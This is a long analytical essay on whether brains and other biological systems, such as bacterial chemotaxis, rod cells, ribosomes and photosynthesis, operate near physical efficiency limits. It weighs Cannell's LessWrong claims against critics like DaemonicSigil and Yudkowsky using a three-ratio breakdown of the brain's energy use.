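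The frontier explanation predicts that pigeon neurons are worse than mammalian neurons in some respect. Researchers could test this by recording from neurons with similar jobs in pigeons and mammals, such as early visual cells, and measuring bits per second, response speed and bits per ATP. If a pigeon neuron conveyed a third as much information as a mammal's, the two would be equally efficient. If it conveyed as much information, as quickly and reliably, mammalian neurons would be off the frontier. A fair test would also have to measure memory and learning, because a neuron with fewer synapses might transmit signals well but store less.

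Bats offer another test because, like birds, they fly and need light brains. If birds and mammals can reach the same frontier, selection should have pushed bat neurons towards the low energy use of bird neurons. If bats have kept typical mammalian neurons despite strong pressure to save weight and energy, mammals are more likely to be stuck on a separate peak. Gene editing could give the most direct evidence. If giving mouse neurons the bird version of a channel or pump saved energy without any loss of function, that would show that mammals had missed an improvement.

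Until someone does such experiments, both explanations fit the pigeon result. If the whole difference is waste, mammalian neurons are about three times less efficient than cells can be. That would be a large failure of selection, but it would explain very little of the gap between neurons and the thermodynamic minimum.

### Optimal with respect to small changes

A participant in a LessWrong discussion of whether biology finds global maxima made a more careful claim than near-optimality. They said that particular cell functions are near a local optimum with respect to small changes in DNA, provided that selection in the ancestral environment was strong enough to maintain those changes against mutation.

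The condition about mutation matters because useful features decay unless selection keeps removing harmful mutations. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations, and selection can remove only a limited number of harmful ones in each generation, so it does little to preserve functions that make little difference to survival. The commenter's example was vitamin C, which most mammals make for themselves. Human ancestors got plenty of it from food, so the gene for making it decayed, and people now get scurvy if their diet lacks it. The condition about small changes explains a much larger shortfall. Nuclear fusion would release vastly more energy from food than digestion does, but no small change to an animal's gut would start a fusion reaction.

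## Whether evolution reaches physical limits outside the brain

Cannell also argues from examples, since we can't tell from theory how close selection has come to the best possible brain. In LessWrong discussions of his essays, he says that evolution has come close to physical limits in so many other places that we should expect the same of the brain. Besides the retina, he points to photosynthesis, which he compares to efficient solar cells, and to genetic copying, which he thinks uses little more than the minimum energy. If someone thinks they have found a design flaw in an organism, he expects them to be wrong.

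One participant doubted that the examples were a fair sample, because biologists may be less likely to publish a finding that some mechanism is mediocre. Cannell expected the opposite bias, since inefficiency in a process under strong selection would be surprising and so more notable. In at least one famous case, though, biologists believed for almost fifty years that a cell was near a physical limit before anyone tested this directly.

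### How bacteria find food

The bacterium *E. coli* finds food by chemotaxis, which means swimming towards higher concentrations of certain chemicals. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly, and sets off in a random direction. As it swims, it compares the current concentration with that of a moment earlier. If the concentration is rising, it tends to swim longer before it tumbles.

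Berg and Purcell, in *Physics of Chemoreception*, calculated in 1977 how accurate this sense could be. Molecules reach the cell at random, so the number that arrive in a given time varies by about the square root of the average. Even a perfect detector therefore misjudges the concentration by a fraction of about

Δc/c ≈ 1/√(D × a × c × T)

where D measures how fast the molecules diffuse, a is the cell's radius, c is the concentration and T is the time spent measuring. For a cell with a radius of 0.8 micrometres and a typical small molecule at 1 micromolar, the error after one second is about 0.14%. If the cell swims at 15 micrometres per second up a gradient that takes over a centimetre to double the concentration, the concentration rises by only about 0.1% in that second. The change is no larger than the error.

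Berg and Purcell used published experiments to calculate that a perfect detector would need about 0.1 to 1.4 seconds to sense the gradients that real bacteria respond to. Since a bacterium swims in one direction for only about a second, they concluded that its design was "nearly optimum". They also inferred that its receptors must be spread widely over its surface and that nearly every molecule it captures must affect its behaviour.

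Other researchers accepted this conclusion. Bialek and Setayeshgar wrote in *Physical limits to biochemical signaling* that Berg and Purcell had shown that noise in counting molecules directly limits chemotaxis. But Berg and Purcell had only calculated what a perfect detector would need. They had no way to measure how much information a real cell has about its surroundings.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, made that measurement. They began by identifying the information that matters to the cell, which is how fast the concentration is changing in proportional terms as it swims. They then calculated how much information about this the arriving molecules carry. In a shallow gradient, the limit per second is about

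γ/(4τ), where γ = 2r g² σ² τ³

Here r is the number of molecules that reach the receptors each second, g is the steepness of the gradient, σ is the cell's typical speed along it and τ is how long the cell keeps its direction. Swimming straight for longer helps a lot, because the concentration changes more and the cell has more molecules to average over.

To find out how much of this information the cell keeps, Mattingly and colleagues measured the activity of an enzyme that relays signals from the receptors to the motors that make the cell tumble. They attached cells to glass, raised and lowered the concentration of aspartate in small steps, and used fluorescent proteins to track the enzyme's activity in each cell. They also measured how much the activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed constant. A large response with small fluctuations would mean that the enzyme's activity carried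 a lot of information.

The fluctuations were large. In shallow gradients, a typical cell kept about 1.4% of the available information at the concentration where it did best, and less at the others. In the steepest gradient Mattingly and colleagues considered, where the concentration rises by about half over a millimetre, it kept about 10%. The share is higher because the signal is so strong that even a poor detector can follow it fairly well and a perfect one can get little more information, not because the cell senses better. They estimate that even a cell better than 95% of the population would be only about five times closer to the limit than a typical one.

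Most of the loss comes from noise inside the cell. Let R be the signal-to-noise ratio at the receptors divided by the ratio that the internal noise alone would allow. The cell keeps a fraction 1/(1 + √R)² of the information, so a fraction of 1.4% means R is about 55.

A bacterium can climb a gradient even if it is often wrong, because its progress adds up over many swims. Berg and Purcell mistakenly assumed that it has to detect the gradient reliably each time it swims in a new direction. In simulations, cells climbed a gradient whose signal was about 35 times weaker than Berg and Purcell's condition requires. Their inference about receptors was also wrong, since bacteria pack their receptors into dense clusters, which would be a poor arrangement if counting molecules were the main difficulty.

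A similar mistake may have affected work on the marine bacterium *Vibrio ordalii*. Other researchers had placed it within about a factor of six of the limit, but they assumed that it measures the gradient in separate windows of a tenth of a second. An ideal cell could average over the 0.45 seconds for which it keeps its direction. Mattingly and colleagues calculate that allowing for this moves the limit about 90 times further away, which would put the bacterium more than 500 times below it.

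### How much the lost information matters

Information benefits a bacterium only by helping it reach food. Mattingly and colleagues derived that a cell climbs a gradient at a speed proportional to the square root of the information it has, and their simulations agreed well with this rule. An ideal cell with the same swimming ability would therefore climb about eight times as fast as a cell that keeps 1.4% of the information, and about three times as fast as one that keeps 10%.

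In *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, Endres (2026) describes the ideal cell's advantage as a few-fold gain in speed and suggests that bacteria may not need more information than they have. He develops this suggestion in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026). A bacterium picks directions at random and adjusts only how long it swims in each. Noise makes some swims too long and others too short, but in shallow gradients these errors cancel out on average. A slime mould cell instead chooses a direction by comparing concentrations across its body, so noise sends it the wrong way.

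Endres is right that the 1.4% figure makes the bacterium sound worse than it is. But the errors cancel only for a given strength of response. A cell with less internal noise could respond more strongly to the same gradient and climb it faster. An eightfold difference in speed also seems large for a skill known to help bacteria reproduce, although Endres objects that the simulations behind this figure rest on the same information theory as the prediction.

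Bacterial populations are so large that selection can act on tiny advantages, so genetic drift is a poor explanation for a loss this big. Mattingly and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The cell must work over a huge range of concentrations and detect many different chemicals with the same cluster of receptors. Amplifying a weak signal may add noise, and a more accurate system might use too much energy. Laboratory strains may have had little need for accuracy, because researchers have long selected them in groups that create steep gradients as they move. If some cells or mutants came close to the limit, this would show that the cell's materials don't rule out better sensing.

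Other studies have found that the same system is well designed in a narrower sense. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (Andrews, Yi and Iglesias, 2006) calculated which frequencies the cell should filter out to separate signal from noise, and the answer agreed well with experiments. The Dutch research council NWO (2015) reported on a theory that an optimal sensing system has no weakest link, because time, energy and proteins all limit its accuracy equally. *E. coli* fits this theory. A bacterium can therefore make good use of noisy parts and still lose about 99% of the information that reaches it.

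### Counting photons

Vision in dim light is a better example for Cannell. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) describes human vision as working near the physical limit of sensitivity, because rods can respond to single photons. *Single-photon detection by rod cells of the retina* (Rieke and Baylor, 1998) reports that a human rod absorbs about half of the blue-green photons that travel along its length, and that about two thirds of those trigger an electrical signal. The rod therefore detects about one in three of these photons.

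Direct measurements of the share of photons that rods detect vary. *Quantum imaging with sub-Poissonian light* (2019) gives 29%, but *Controllable stimulation of retinal rod cells using single photons* (2013) found only 6%. Most of the difference was in absorption, since the rods in the 2013 experiment responded to half of the photons they absorbed but absorbed only 12%. Artificial detectors can now register more than 90% of photons, although the best ones work only at a few degrees above absolute zero.

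The visual system as a whole does less well than a single rod. *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2012) reports that the eye's efficiency is 3% to 6% when measured by testing what people can see, but 10% to 30% when estimated from losses within the eye. Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues found one reason for the additional loss in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding* (2024). In the pathway that people use to detect dim flashes, a signal gets through only if at least two photons produce responses within a group of about 2,000 rods. This removes much of the noise, but also many real single-photon signals.

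As a result, how close human vision comes to the limit depends on the task. When five people judged which of two dim flashes was brighter, their average performance was close to the limit set by random variation in the number of photons, but they were far from it when they judged which of two intervals contained a flash.

Researchers also dispute whether people can see a single photon. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, reported that people detected one more often than chance would predict. Kilpeläinen and colleagues say they ran nearly identical experiments with more trials and found no such ability.

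Even a perfect photon counter could waste energy, and rods use a lot of it. Ions flow into a rod continuously in the dark, and light reduces the flow. In a toad rod that Rieke and Baylor describe, the current was about 18 picoamperes, or roughly 110 million ions a second. If the pumps remove three ions for each ATP molecule, the rod uses nearly 40 million ATP a second in darkness. If one photon arrived every minute, the rod would use over 2 billion ATP per photon. This energy use may well be worthwhile for an animal that hunts at night, but it means that sensitivity near a physical limit is not evidence that a cell also uses close to the minimum possible energy.

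### Building proteins

The best evidence for Cannell comes from protein synthesis, because there the limit concerns both energy and information. A ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells, reads a genetic message and adds one amino acid at a time. Each time, it has to select one of 20 kinds. In 2017, Christopher Kempes, David Wolpert and colleagues treated this as a computation that turns 20 possibilities into one. If all 20 are equally likely, the generalised Landauer limit is

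kT ln 20 ≈ 3 kT

for each amino acid. The cell uses the equivalent of about four ATP molecules, or 80 to 100 kT, which is 27 to 33 times the minimum. Copying DNA into RNA gives a similar ratio. Selecting one of four letters requires at least kT ln 4, or about 1.4 kT, and the cell uses about two ATP, or 40 to 50 kT.

By Cannell's standard, protein synthesis is even closer to the limit. Selecting one of 20 amino acids involves about 4.3 bits, so the ribosome uses roughly 20 kT per bit. It makes about one mistake per 1,000 to 10,000 amino acids. The formula Cannell uses for irreversible devices gives a minimum of 7 to 9 kT per bit for that error rate. The ribosome would then use no more than about three times the minimum, not counting the energy the cell uses to make amino acids, messenger RNA and ribosomes.

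Participants in the LessWrong discussions also cited a 2013 calculation by the physicist Jeremy England, who estimated that a growing *E. coli* cell releases less than six times as much heat as thermodynamics requires. He calculated that minimum for a self-copying machine with the bacterium's growth rate and durability. A machine that fell apart more easily could have a lower minimum. The estimate therefore compares the bacterium with equally durable machines, and it does not measure how efficiently the bacterium processes information.

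### Enzymes and photosynthesis

Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. An enzyme can't convert molecules faster than diffusion brings them to it, and this physical limit corresponds to a rate constant of about 10⁸ to 10⁹ per second for each mole per litre of the molecule. A few enzymes reach this range, including triosephosphate isomerase, which helps to break down sugar and is often presented in textbooks as an example of a perfect enzyme.

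In 2011, Arren Bar-Even and colleagues gathered published measurements for several thousand enzymes and found that the typical one has a rate constant of about 10⁵ M⁻¹s⁻¹, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times below the diffusion limit. Enzymes in central metabolism, which supplies energy and basic building materials, were about 30 times faster on average than those that make more specialised substances. This is what we'd expect if selection stops improving an enzyme once another step limits the whole process, because extra speed then brings little benefit.

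The first step of photosynthesis is far more efficient than the process as a whole. Under good conditions, nearly every photon that a plant's light-gathering molecules absorb moves an electron, so Cannell's comparison with solar cells is fair for this step. But plants can use only about half of the energy in sunlight, and they lose much of that in later reactions. In 2008, Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated that most plants could store no more than 4.6% of the sun's energy as plant matter, and that the limit was 6% for plants such as maize, which concentrate carbon dioxide in their leaves. Over a whole season, the best crops of these two types stored 2.4% and 3.7%, respectively.

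Commercial solar panels turn more than 20% of the energy in sunlight into electricity, but comparing them with plants isn't quite fair, because plants make chemical fuel and build themselves. In 2011, Robert Blankenship and colleagues compared plants with solar panels that split water to make hydrogen fuel. These panels stored around 10% of the energy in sunlight, more than twice as much as the best crops.

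One cause of the plants' losses is Rubisco, the enzyme that takes carbon dioxide out of the air. Each of its active sites processes only about three molecules a second in a typical plant. It also reacts with oxygen instead of carbon dioxide roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time, and the plant uses energy to undo the damage. Selection on Rubisco must have been strong for billions of years, since nearly all life depends on it.

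In 2006, Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews argued that Rubisco may nevertheless be almost perfectly optimised. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are so alike that an enzyme can distinguish them well only by binding tightly to an intermediate stage of the carbon dioxide reaction, which slows it down. Each species' Rubisco would then have the best compromise between speed and selectivity for its conditions.

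Later evidence has weakened this view. When Avi Flamholz and colleagues examined about 300 Rubiscos in 2019, they found that the trade-off between speed and accuracy was looser than it had seemed in smaller samples. In 2021, Jacques Bouvier and colleagues argued that part of the remaining correlation arose because related species inherit similar enzymes. After correcting for this, they concluded that ancestry had limited Rubisco's evolution more than the trade-offs had. Tcherkez and Farquhar disputed their analysis.

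Even a strict trade-off would limit only Rubisco, not every way of capturing carbon dioxide. Some bacteria have an unrelated family of enzymes that capture it several times faster than plant Rubisco and don't also react with oxygen. Plants would need a different set of reactions to use these enzymes for growth, and no series of small, useful changes seems to have produced one. Rubisco may therefore be a local optimum, better than similar alternatives but not the best possible, and the brain could be one too.

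### What the cases suggest about neurons

The table shows how far each process is from its limit. The figures for the ion pump and neural signals come from the estimates given earlier.

| Process | What the limit applies to | Distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ion pump in a neuron | Use of the energy in ATP | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Rod cell | Photons detected | About 3 times |
| Protein synthesis | Energy per amino acid | About 30 times |
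| Chemotaxis in *E. coli* | Information per second | 10 to more than 100 times |
| Typical enzyme | Speed | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Signals in the fly's eye | Energy per bit | 300,000 to 360 million times |

These distances from physical limits measure different things, so they can't be ranked exactly. In most of the processes closest to their limits, one kind of molecule or cell performs a simple physical task, such as pumping an ion or catching a photon. These also tend to be tasks where any improvement helps the organism. Processes with many steps are further from their limits. The eye as a whole detects a smaller share of photons than a rod does, and photosynthesis loses most of its energy after a nearly perfect first step.

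Strong selection is not enough to bring a trait to its physical limit, as Rubisco shows. Simplicity isn't enough either, because most enzymes have a single task and are still slow. The pattern rests on only a few cases, and most of them are well known because physicists could calculate a limit and suspected that life came close to it. Bar-Even's survey is less open to this bias because it covered thousands of enzymes, not just famous ones, and it found that the typical enzyme performs far from the limit.

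If the pattern holds, a neuron's basic parts should be closer to their physical limits than the neuron as a whole. The ion pump fits, and sodium channels would too if Levy and colleagues are right about how little energy the channels need to switch. Bacterial chemotaxis is probably the best comparison for the whole neuron, because both pass a signal through several noisy stages before acting on it. A neuron also has to carry signals much further than a bacterium and respond within milliseconds, which gives it more ways to fall short of its limits.

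Half of these limits don't concern energy. The limit on chemotaxis concerns information and the limit on enzymes concerns speed, while a rod cell detects photons well partly because it uses so much energy. Selection that pushes a cell towards one limit can push it away from another, so how well rods detect photons is a poor reason to expect brains to be near the minimum energy for computing.

In protein synthesis, a cell processes information using roughly one ATP molecule per bit, while signals in the fly's eye use 10,000 to 10 million per bit. Both processes evolved in cells that run on ATP, so a general belief that evolution finds near-optimal designs isn't enough to determine which of them the brain should resemble.

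## Efficient under constraints versus close to a physical limit

A ribosome and a light-sensing cell in a fly's eye could both be close to the best that cells can do at their jobs, even though they use vastly different amounts of energy per bit. Similarly, a brain could be about as energy-efficient as cells allow and still use millions of times the energy that physics requires. This is the difference between steps 5 and 6 of the energy argument, and we can make it exact by writing the brain's energy use as a product of three ratios.

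### Splitting the gap into three ratios

Take a single task, such as recognising a face within half a second with at most one mistake in a hundred tries. The time limit and the error rate are part of the task, because a slower or less reliable device can usually use less energy. For that task, let

- E_brain be the energy that the brain uses,
- E_cell be the least energy that any device evolution could build from cells would use,
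- E_irr be the least that any irreversible device would use, whatever its material, and
- E_min be the least that any device physics allows would use.

Then

E_brain / E_min = (E_brain / E_cell) × (E_cell / E_irr) × (E_irr / E_min)

The design ratio, E_brain / E_cell, measures the waste that selection has not removed. The materials ratio, E_cell / E_irr, measures the extra energy used because the computer is built from cells. The reversibility ratio, E_irr / E_min, measures the extra energy used because the energy of every signal is turned into heat.

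None of the ratios can be below 1 if each set of devices includes the one before it. The materials ratio may not meet this condition. If Frank is right that some brain processes may be close to reversible, the best cellular device might recover part of its energy and so use less than any irreversible device. The materials ratio could then be below 1, though the equation would still hold.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They describe three imaginary brains that all use 3 million times the minimum energy.

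| Imaginary brain | Design ratio | Materials ratio | Reversibility ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good design, poor materials | 1.5 | 20,000 | 100 | 3 million |
| Poor design, good materials | 3,000 | 10 | 100 | 3 million |
| Close to the conventional limit | 1.5 | 5 | 400,000 | 3 million |

In the brain with good design and poor materials, selection has done nearly all it could, because the best possible rearrangement of its cells would save only a third of its energy. In the brain with poor design, a better arrangement of the same kind of cells would save more than 99.9%. The third brain is roughly the one Cannell describes, within a factor of ten of the best irreversible device but far from the best reversible one. Someone who knew only the total couldn't tell which of the three brains they had.

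Evolution is evidence about the design ratio alone, because selection never had the chance to choose between ions and other charge carriers. Even for the design ratio the evidence is incomplete, because evolution depends on its own history in a way that a global search for the best design does not, as Brette points out in *Is optimization a good metaphor of evolution?*

The boundary between design and materials is also a little vague, because nobody knows everything that cells could build. Cable bacteria conduct electrons over centimetres along fibres in their own cells. If some animal could have evolved nerves from fibres like these, and those nerves worked better than axons, part of the apparent materials penalty would really be a failure of selection to find the better design.

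The evidence for the other two ratios has to come from physics and engineering. It includes Bryant and Machta's bound on the energy needed to send a bit through a membrane, and any working device made of other materials. A machine that did the brain's task with a hundredth of the energy would prove that the product of the ratios is at least 100. But if a machine uses more energy than the brain, that doesn't show the product is small, because a better machine may be possible.

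Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that if brains were a million times above the thermodynamic limit, chips should have overtaken them in energy efficiency long before miniaturisation ran out. Instead, he says, miniaturisation is ending while brains are still ahead. Unlike evolution, this comparison provides evidence about engineering. It shows that the materials ratio is hard to exploit with silicon transistors, but difficulties with one technology can't show that the ratio is small.

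### Why the task has to stay fixed

The ratios are meaningful only for a specified task, and a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* argues that Cannell's comparison goes wrong on this point. A computer that performs a million floating-point operations a second can take in a million pairs of numbers and return their sums or products, which anyone can check from outside. A million "synaptic operations" a second is a count of events inside the brain and doesn't correspond to any such result.

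The brain's energy efficiency relative to a chip can vary enormously with the task. Suppose someone takes two minutes to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper. A 20-watt brain uses 2,400 joules in that time, while a multiplier circuit on an ordinary chip uses around a trillionth of a joule, so the brain uses more than 10¹⁵ times as much energy. This comparison is accurate but uninformative, because brains did not evolve to do long multiplication. Measuring the energy a chip needs to imitate every synapse is instead unfair to the chip, because it requires the chip to copy the brain's method rather than just produce the same results.

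The same comment recommends Joe Carlsmith's approach in an Open Philanthropy report on how much computing power would match the human brain. Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to reproduce what the brain does, and warned that the most efficient method might not resemble the brain's.

Energy is also only one possible measure. In the discussion of Cannell's work, the LessWrong user Vaniver observed that birds may use fewer calories per mile than a jet, but that the jet has a higher top speed and carries more passengers. Another user, DirectedEvolution, asked in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* why energy, size and operations per second should matter more than, say, how many brain-sized intelligences one could produce in a year. These objections don't affect the energy ratios, but they limit what anyone can conclude from them about how good brains are in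 general.

### How the claim changed between 2022 and 2023

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell usually attached conditions to his conclusions. He argued that the brain's energy use was near the limit "given its size", that its wiring was near the limit given the layout of its connections, and that its slow speed was probably efficient for its energy budget. He restricted his predictions about AI hardware to "non-exotic, irreversible computers". He also called the limits "fundamental", which was not entirely consistent with these conditions, but a careful reader could see which devices he was excluding.

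Conditions like these make a claim of optimality easier to satisfy. Each one rules out some competing devices, so the lowest energy use among the remaining devices either stays the same or rises toward the brain's. With enough conditions, the claim becomes trivial because the human brain is the only device left in the comparison.

The 2023 post attacked Yudkowsky's view that AI will probably cause human extinction, and its language was less careful. Cannell wrote that Yudkowsky had put the brain about a million times above "thermodynamic limits" and was "completely out of his depth". He also wrote that cells "operate directly at thermodynamic efficiency limits". Readers could easily take this to mean that no device could do much better.

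DaemonicSigil's reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, called this a motte and bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. The bold claim was that the brain is near the limits set by thermodynamics, but the arguments for it were about how hard it would be to build anything better. DaemonicSigil called the thermodynamic claim the motte, although that term usually refers to the modest claim.

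The wording mattered because physicists trust thermodynamics more than almost any other theory. An argument that really followed from it would be nearly as good as a mathematical proof. DaemonicSigil said such an argument should be about energy, entropy and the reversibility of physical laws, and should not depend on how soon someone discovers a room-temperature superconductor.

Another participant then suggested that Cannell was using "near thermodynamic efficiency limits for computation" as shorthand for a longer statement, that the brain is near the limit of what is possible unless someone makes progress on reversible computing, which seems very hard and may be impossible. The participant said the longer statement is less impressive, and for good reason. Cannell agreed that this was fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation", which was what he had nearly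 always meant.

Cannell probably wasn't trying to mislead anyone. One reader who had questioned him at length thought he was presenting many arguments at different stages of development all at once, with the clarifications buried deep in the comments. Cannell has also revised the 2023 post since DaemonicSigil quoted it, and he now says there that he and Yudkowsky are both discussing conventional irreversible computation.

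That paragraph depends on a reading of what Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky blamed the brain's inefficiency on the thousands of ions that neurons pump in and out, and Cannell argues that this detail would be irrelevant in a comparison with some exotic reversible machine. But Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature". That figure covers the whole product, and ion pumping is a reasonable explanation for a large part of it.

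In the comments on DaemonicSigil's essay, Cannell argued that Yudkowsky either wrongly thought the brain was a million times above the limit for conventional computers, or was talking about reversible computers and so agreed that the brain was efficient for a conventional one. Yudkowsky could also be right about the total without having any view on how it divides among the three ratios, and the materials ratio could be large as well as the reversibility ratio.

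Yudkowsky's argument has a similar weakness in the opposite direction. He concluded from the energy figure that "biology is simply not that efficient" and argued that the brain's software must be inefficient too. But energy use far above the physical minimum doesn't show that evolution produces bad designs. The imaginary brain with good design and poor materials also uses millions of times the minimum, and almost all of that excess comes from its materials.

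### Whether the conventional limit is the one that matters

Cannell defends the conventional limit as the relevant one in practice, because engineers know how to build irreversible computers, while reversible ones may never be practical at room temperature. In 2023 he described the field of reversible computing as roughly one researcher, Michael Frank, and some graduate students. He was also responding to a prediction about near-term AI on ordinary chips. He compared his task to checking whether a planned nuclear test will set the atmosphere on fire, which doesn't require proving that no future technology ever could.

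This answer is reasonable for a short-term forecast, because a computer that nobody can build for fifty years won't affect the next five. But the claim is then about engineering, and it could become false without any change in physics. DaemonicSigil makes this point about connections between parts of a computer, which lose no energy if they use light or superconductors. Anyone who relies on those being impractical is assuming that nobody will make either of them work or invent a third kind.

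Superconductors show how such a forecast could prove right or wrong. Some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator would use about 2.9 joules to move each joule of heat from there into a room at 300 kelvin. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy for unavoidable erasures would be about a quarter as high at 77 kelvin, but the refrigerator's energy use would exactly cancel this saving. Cooling could still save a great deal of energy if most of a machine's energy goes into its wires, as Cannell believes.

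Cannell's conventional limit also applies more narrowly than its name suggests, as the Ethernet example showed. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a comment by one of the contest's winners, a LessWrong user called spxtr, who calculated the heat loss in 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal power enters the cable at 5 gigahertz, about 0.09 watts reaches the other end and the rest becomes heat. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives this cable a capacity of about 160 gigabits a second, so the loss is roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure for an irreversible wire.

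The calculation leaves out the receiver, and this cable is also far too thick for a brain or a chip. But if Cannell's figures apply only to thin wires, the best irreversible device could use less energy than he supposes, and the materials ratio could be correspondingly larger.

### Is efficiency the default assumption?

In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, Cannell also argued that anyone who doubts the brain's efficiency needs evidence, because the default hypothesis is now "that the brain is efficient in most respects". In his view, evolution produced large brains slowly because it was not selecting for intelligence, rather than because it is slow or wasteful. He holds that when intelligence was useful, evolution found near-optimal designs for learning machines, long before humans appeared.

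The journalist Kevin Kelly, writing about AI, similarly asked what evidence we have that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay written in reply, notes that Kelly offered no positive evidence that we are. It attributes the limits on human thought mostly to biology. Brains have to conserve energy, get rid of heat, fit through a birth canal and protect themselves from disease, and evolution selected them for reproducing in social groups, which is a different skill from solving problems in general.

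The essay also has an argument that bears on the design ratio. If brains were on a Pareto frontier of mental abilities, people who were better at one would tend to be worse at another. But people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, which suggests that most people are somewhere inside the frontier. It doesn't show how far inside, because people differ in harmful mutations, nutrition and illness, and someone lucky in all of these might be close to the frontier. The tests also don't measure how much energy each person's brain uses.

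A LessWrong reader answered Cannell more directly. Cannell's essay had examined a few properties, such as energy use, heat and the number of steps a signal goes through before the brain responds. The reader pointed out that selection had acted on all of these strongly and for a long time, and that they are fairly easy to improve because adjusting them takes no elaborate genetic machinery. The reader argued that to make efficiency the default assumption, Cannell would have to test hard cases, including recent abilities such as language and features so complex that the genome might not have room to specify them.

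The reader then argued that a rat brain should also look nearly optimal by every measure in Cannell's essay. Someone applying his argument before humans evolved would have concluded that no animal could become dramatically better at reasoning than a rat. The reader also asked why, if language made the difference, human language should be close to optimal, and why there should be no further ability that matters as much.

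Cannell replied that rat and human brains have much the same design at different sizes. In his view, the brain is a general learning system made from a few kinds of tissue, such as cortex and cerebellum, and evolution has kept its overall plan in very different lineages. The human brain is an ordinary primate brain, three or four times larger, and humans have a longer childhood in which to learn. He estimates that the extra size and time together gave humans about ten times as much computation for learning. Language then let people learn from earlier generations, so the knowledge available to each person grew with the population.

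Other large-brained animals are consistent with part of this answer. *Brain Efficiency* gives the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice the human figure of about 20 billion. Neuron count alone can't explain what humans do, so language and culture may be part of the explanation.

Cannell's answer is consistent with his claim about energy, since rat and human neurons should both pass the same tests if both are efficient. But it separates efficiency from ability. If a rat brain and a human brain can be equally close to the energy limit when only the human can write books, then we can infer very little from that closeness about what a different brain could do.

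He answers the question about further abilities by calling language a one-time transition. Language lets ideas spread between brains somewhat as programs spread between computers, and no machine is more general than a universal computer. That is true of the range of problems a machine can solve with unlimited time and memory. It doesn't determine how much energy or time the machine needs, so it doesn't rule out a large improvement in either.

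The right default assumption depends on the part of the brain and the ratio in question. A design ratio near 1 is a sensible default for an ancient part such as the sodium pump. It is less sensible for the arrangement of the human cortex, and there is reason for caution even about ordinary mammalian neurons, since pigeon neurons use less energy. The success of evolution doesn't justify any default for the materials and reversibility ratios.

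### Where engineers could do better than evolution

Another LessWrong comment on Cannell's essay gives a short list of places where someone should expect to beat evolution. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would probably agree with it.

Evolution may have left room for improvement in recent traits. Whatever separates humans from other apes has had little time to improve, and the comment suggests Broca's area, a part of the cortex involved in speech, as an example. An engineer may also find improvements that evolution missed, because an engineer can change many parts of a system at once and move from one local optimum to a better one far away, without having to keep every intermediate version alive. Room for improvement of either kind would show up as a design ratio above 1.

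The comment then discusses constraints that no longer apply. Some come from the environment, such as the scarcity of food. Others are structural, such as the width of the birth canal or the need to make everything out of cells. The comment's author expected this group to be by far the most important. The need to use cells is the same thing as the materials ratio. The birth canal limits the size of a brain but does not directly affect its efficiency.

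Plentiful energy makes efficiency matter less without changing any of the ratios. A computer that used 1,000 times as much power as the brain would need 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost $2 an hour, which is cheap for skilled work, but an animal that had to find that much energy as food would die. Cannell largely accepted this point when another participant made a similar comparison, though he added that energy efficiency matters a great deal for robots.

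As a special case of a changed environment, evolution may not have selected strongly for general abilities, because most animals' surroundings changed slowly. The comment's example is the digger wasp *Sphex*. A female brings paralysed prey to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and may do this many times. The routine works well in the wild, where prey rarely moves by itself, but someone designing a wasp for unfamiliar situations would build it differently.

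Cannell disagreed most about recent traits. If the human brain is only an enlarged primate brain with a longer childhood, it has few new parts that could be badly designed. He agreed that technology can beat evolution because it doesn't have to build everything from self-copying cells and common local materials. Jet aircraft and chip factories need rare elements and high-energy processes that no organism could manage. But he thought the main benefit was high power density, which is useful for engines and fast processors, rather than lower energy use per operation.

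That may be a fair description of the technology we have, but as an argument about limits it depends on his calculation that thin wires can't use much less energy than they do. Another reader had told him that either the brain's constraints also apply to engineered hardware, or we can learn little from the brain's efficiency within those constraints about how far hardware could surpass it.

### What would make the strong conclusion true

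The brain is within a factor of ten of the physical limit only if the three ratios multiply to less than ten. If they were equal, each would have to be below about 2.2. One large ratio would rule this out, even if the other two were close to one.

A design ratio this small would mean that no arrangement of cells could do the same work with much less energy than the brain uses. Showing this would require evidence about the wiring and organisation of the whole brain, as well as its pumps and synapses. A materials ratio this small would mean that switching to any other irreversible technology, such as electrons in metal or light in glass, would save almost no energy on the same task at the brain's speed.

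The reversibility ratio is the hardest to reduce, even with Cannell's own numbers. He puts the minimum energy for a reliable irreversible bit at about 50 times the Landauer limit. A reversible device could approach the Landauer limit if the task left it enough time, and it might also avoid many of the erasures. For reliable bits at slow speeds, the reversibility ratio alone is therefore about 50 or more, so the brain can't be within a factor of ten of the physical limit even if its design and materials are perfect.

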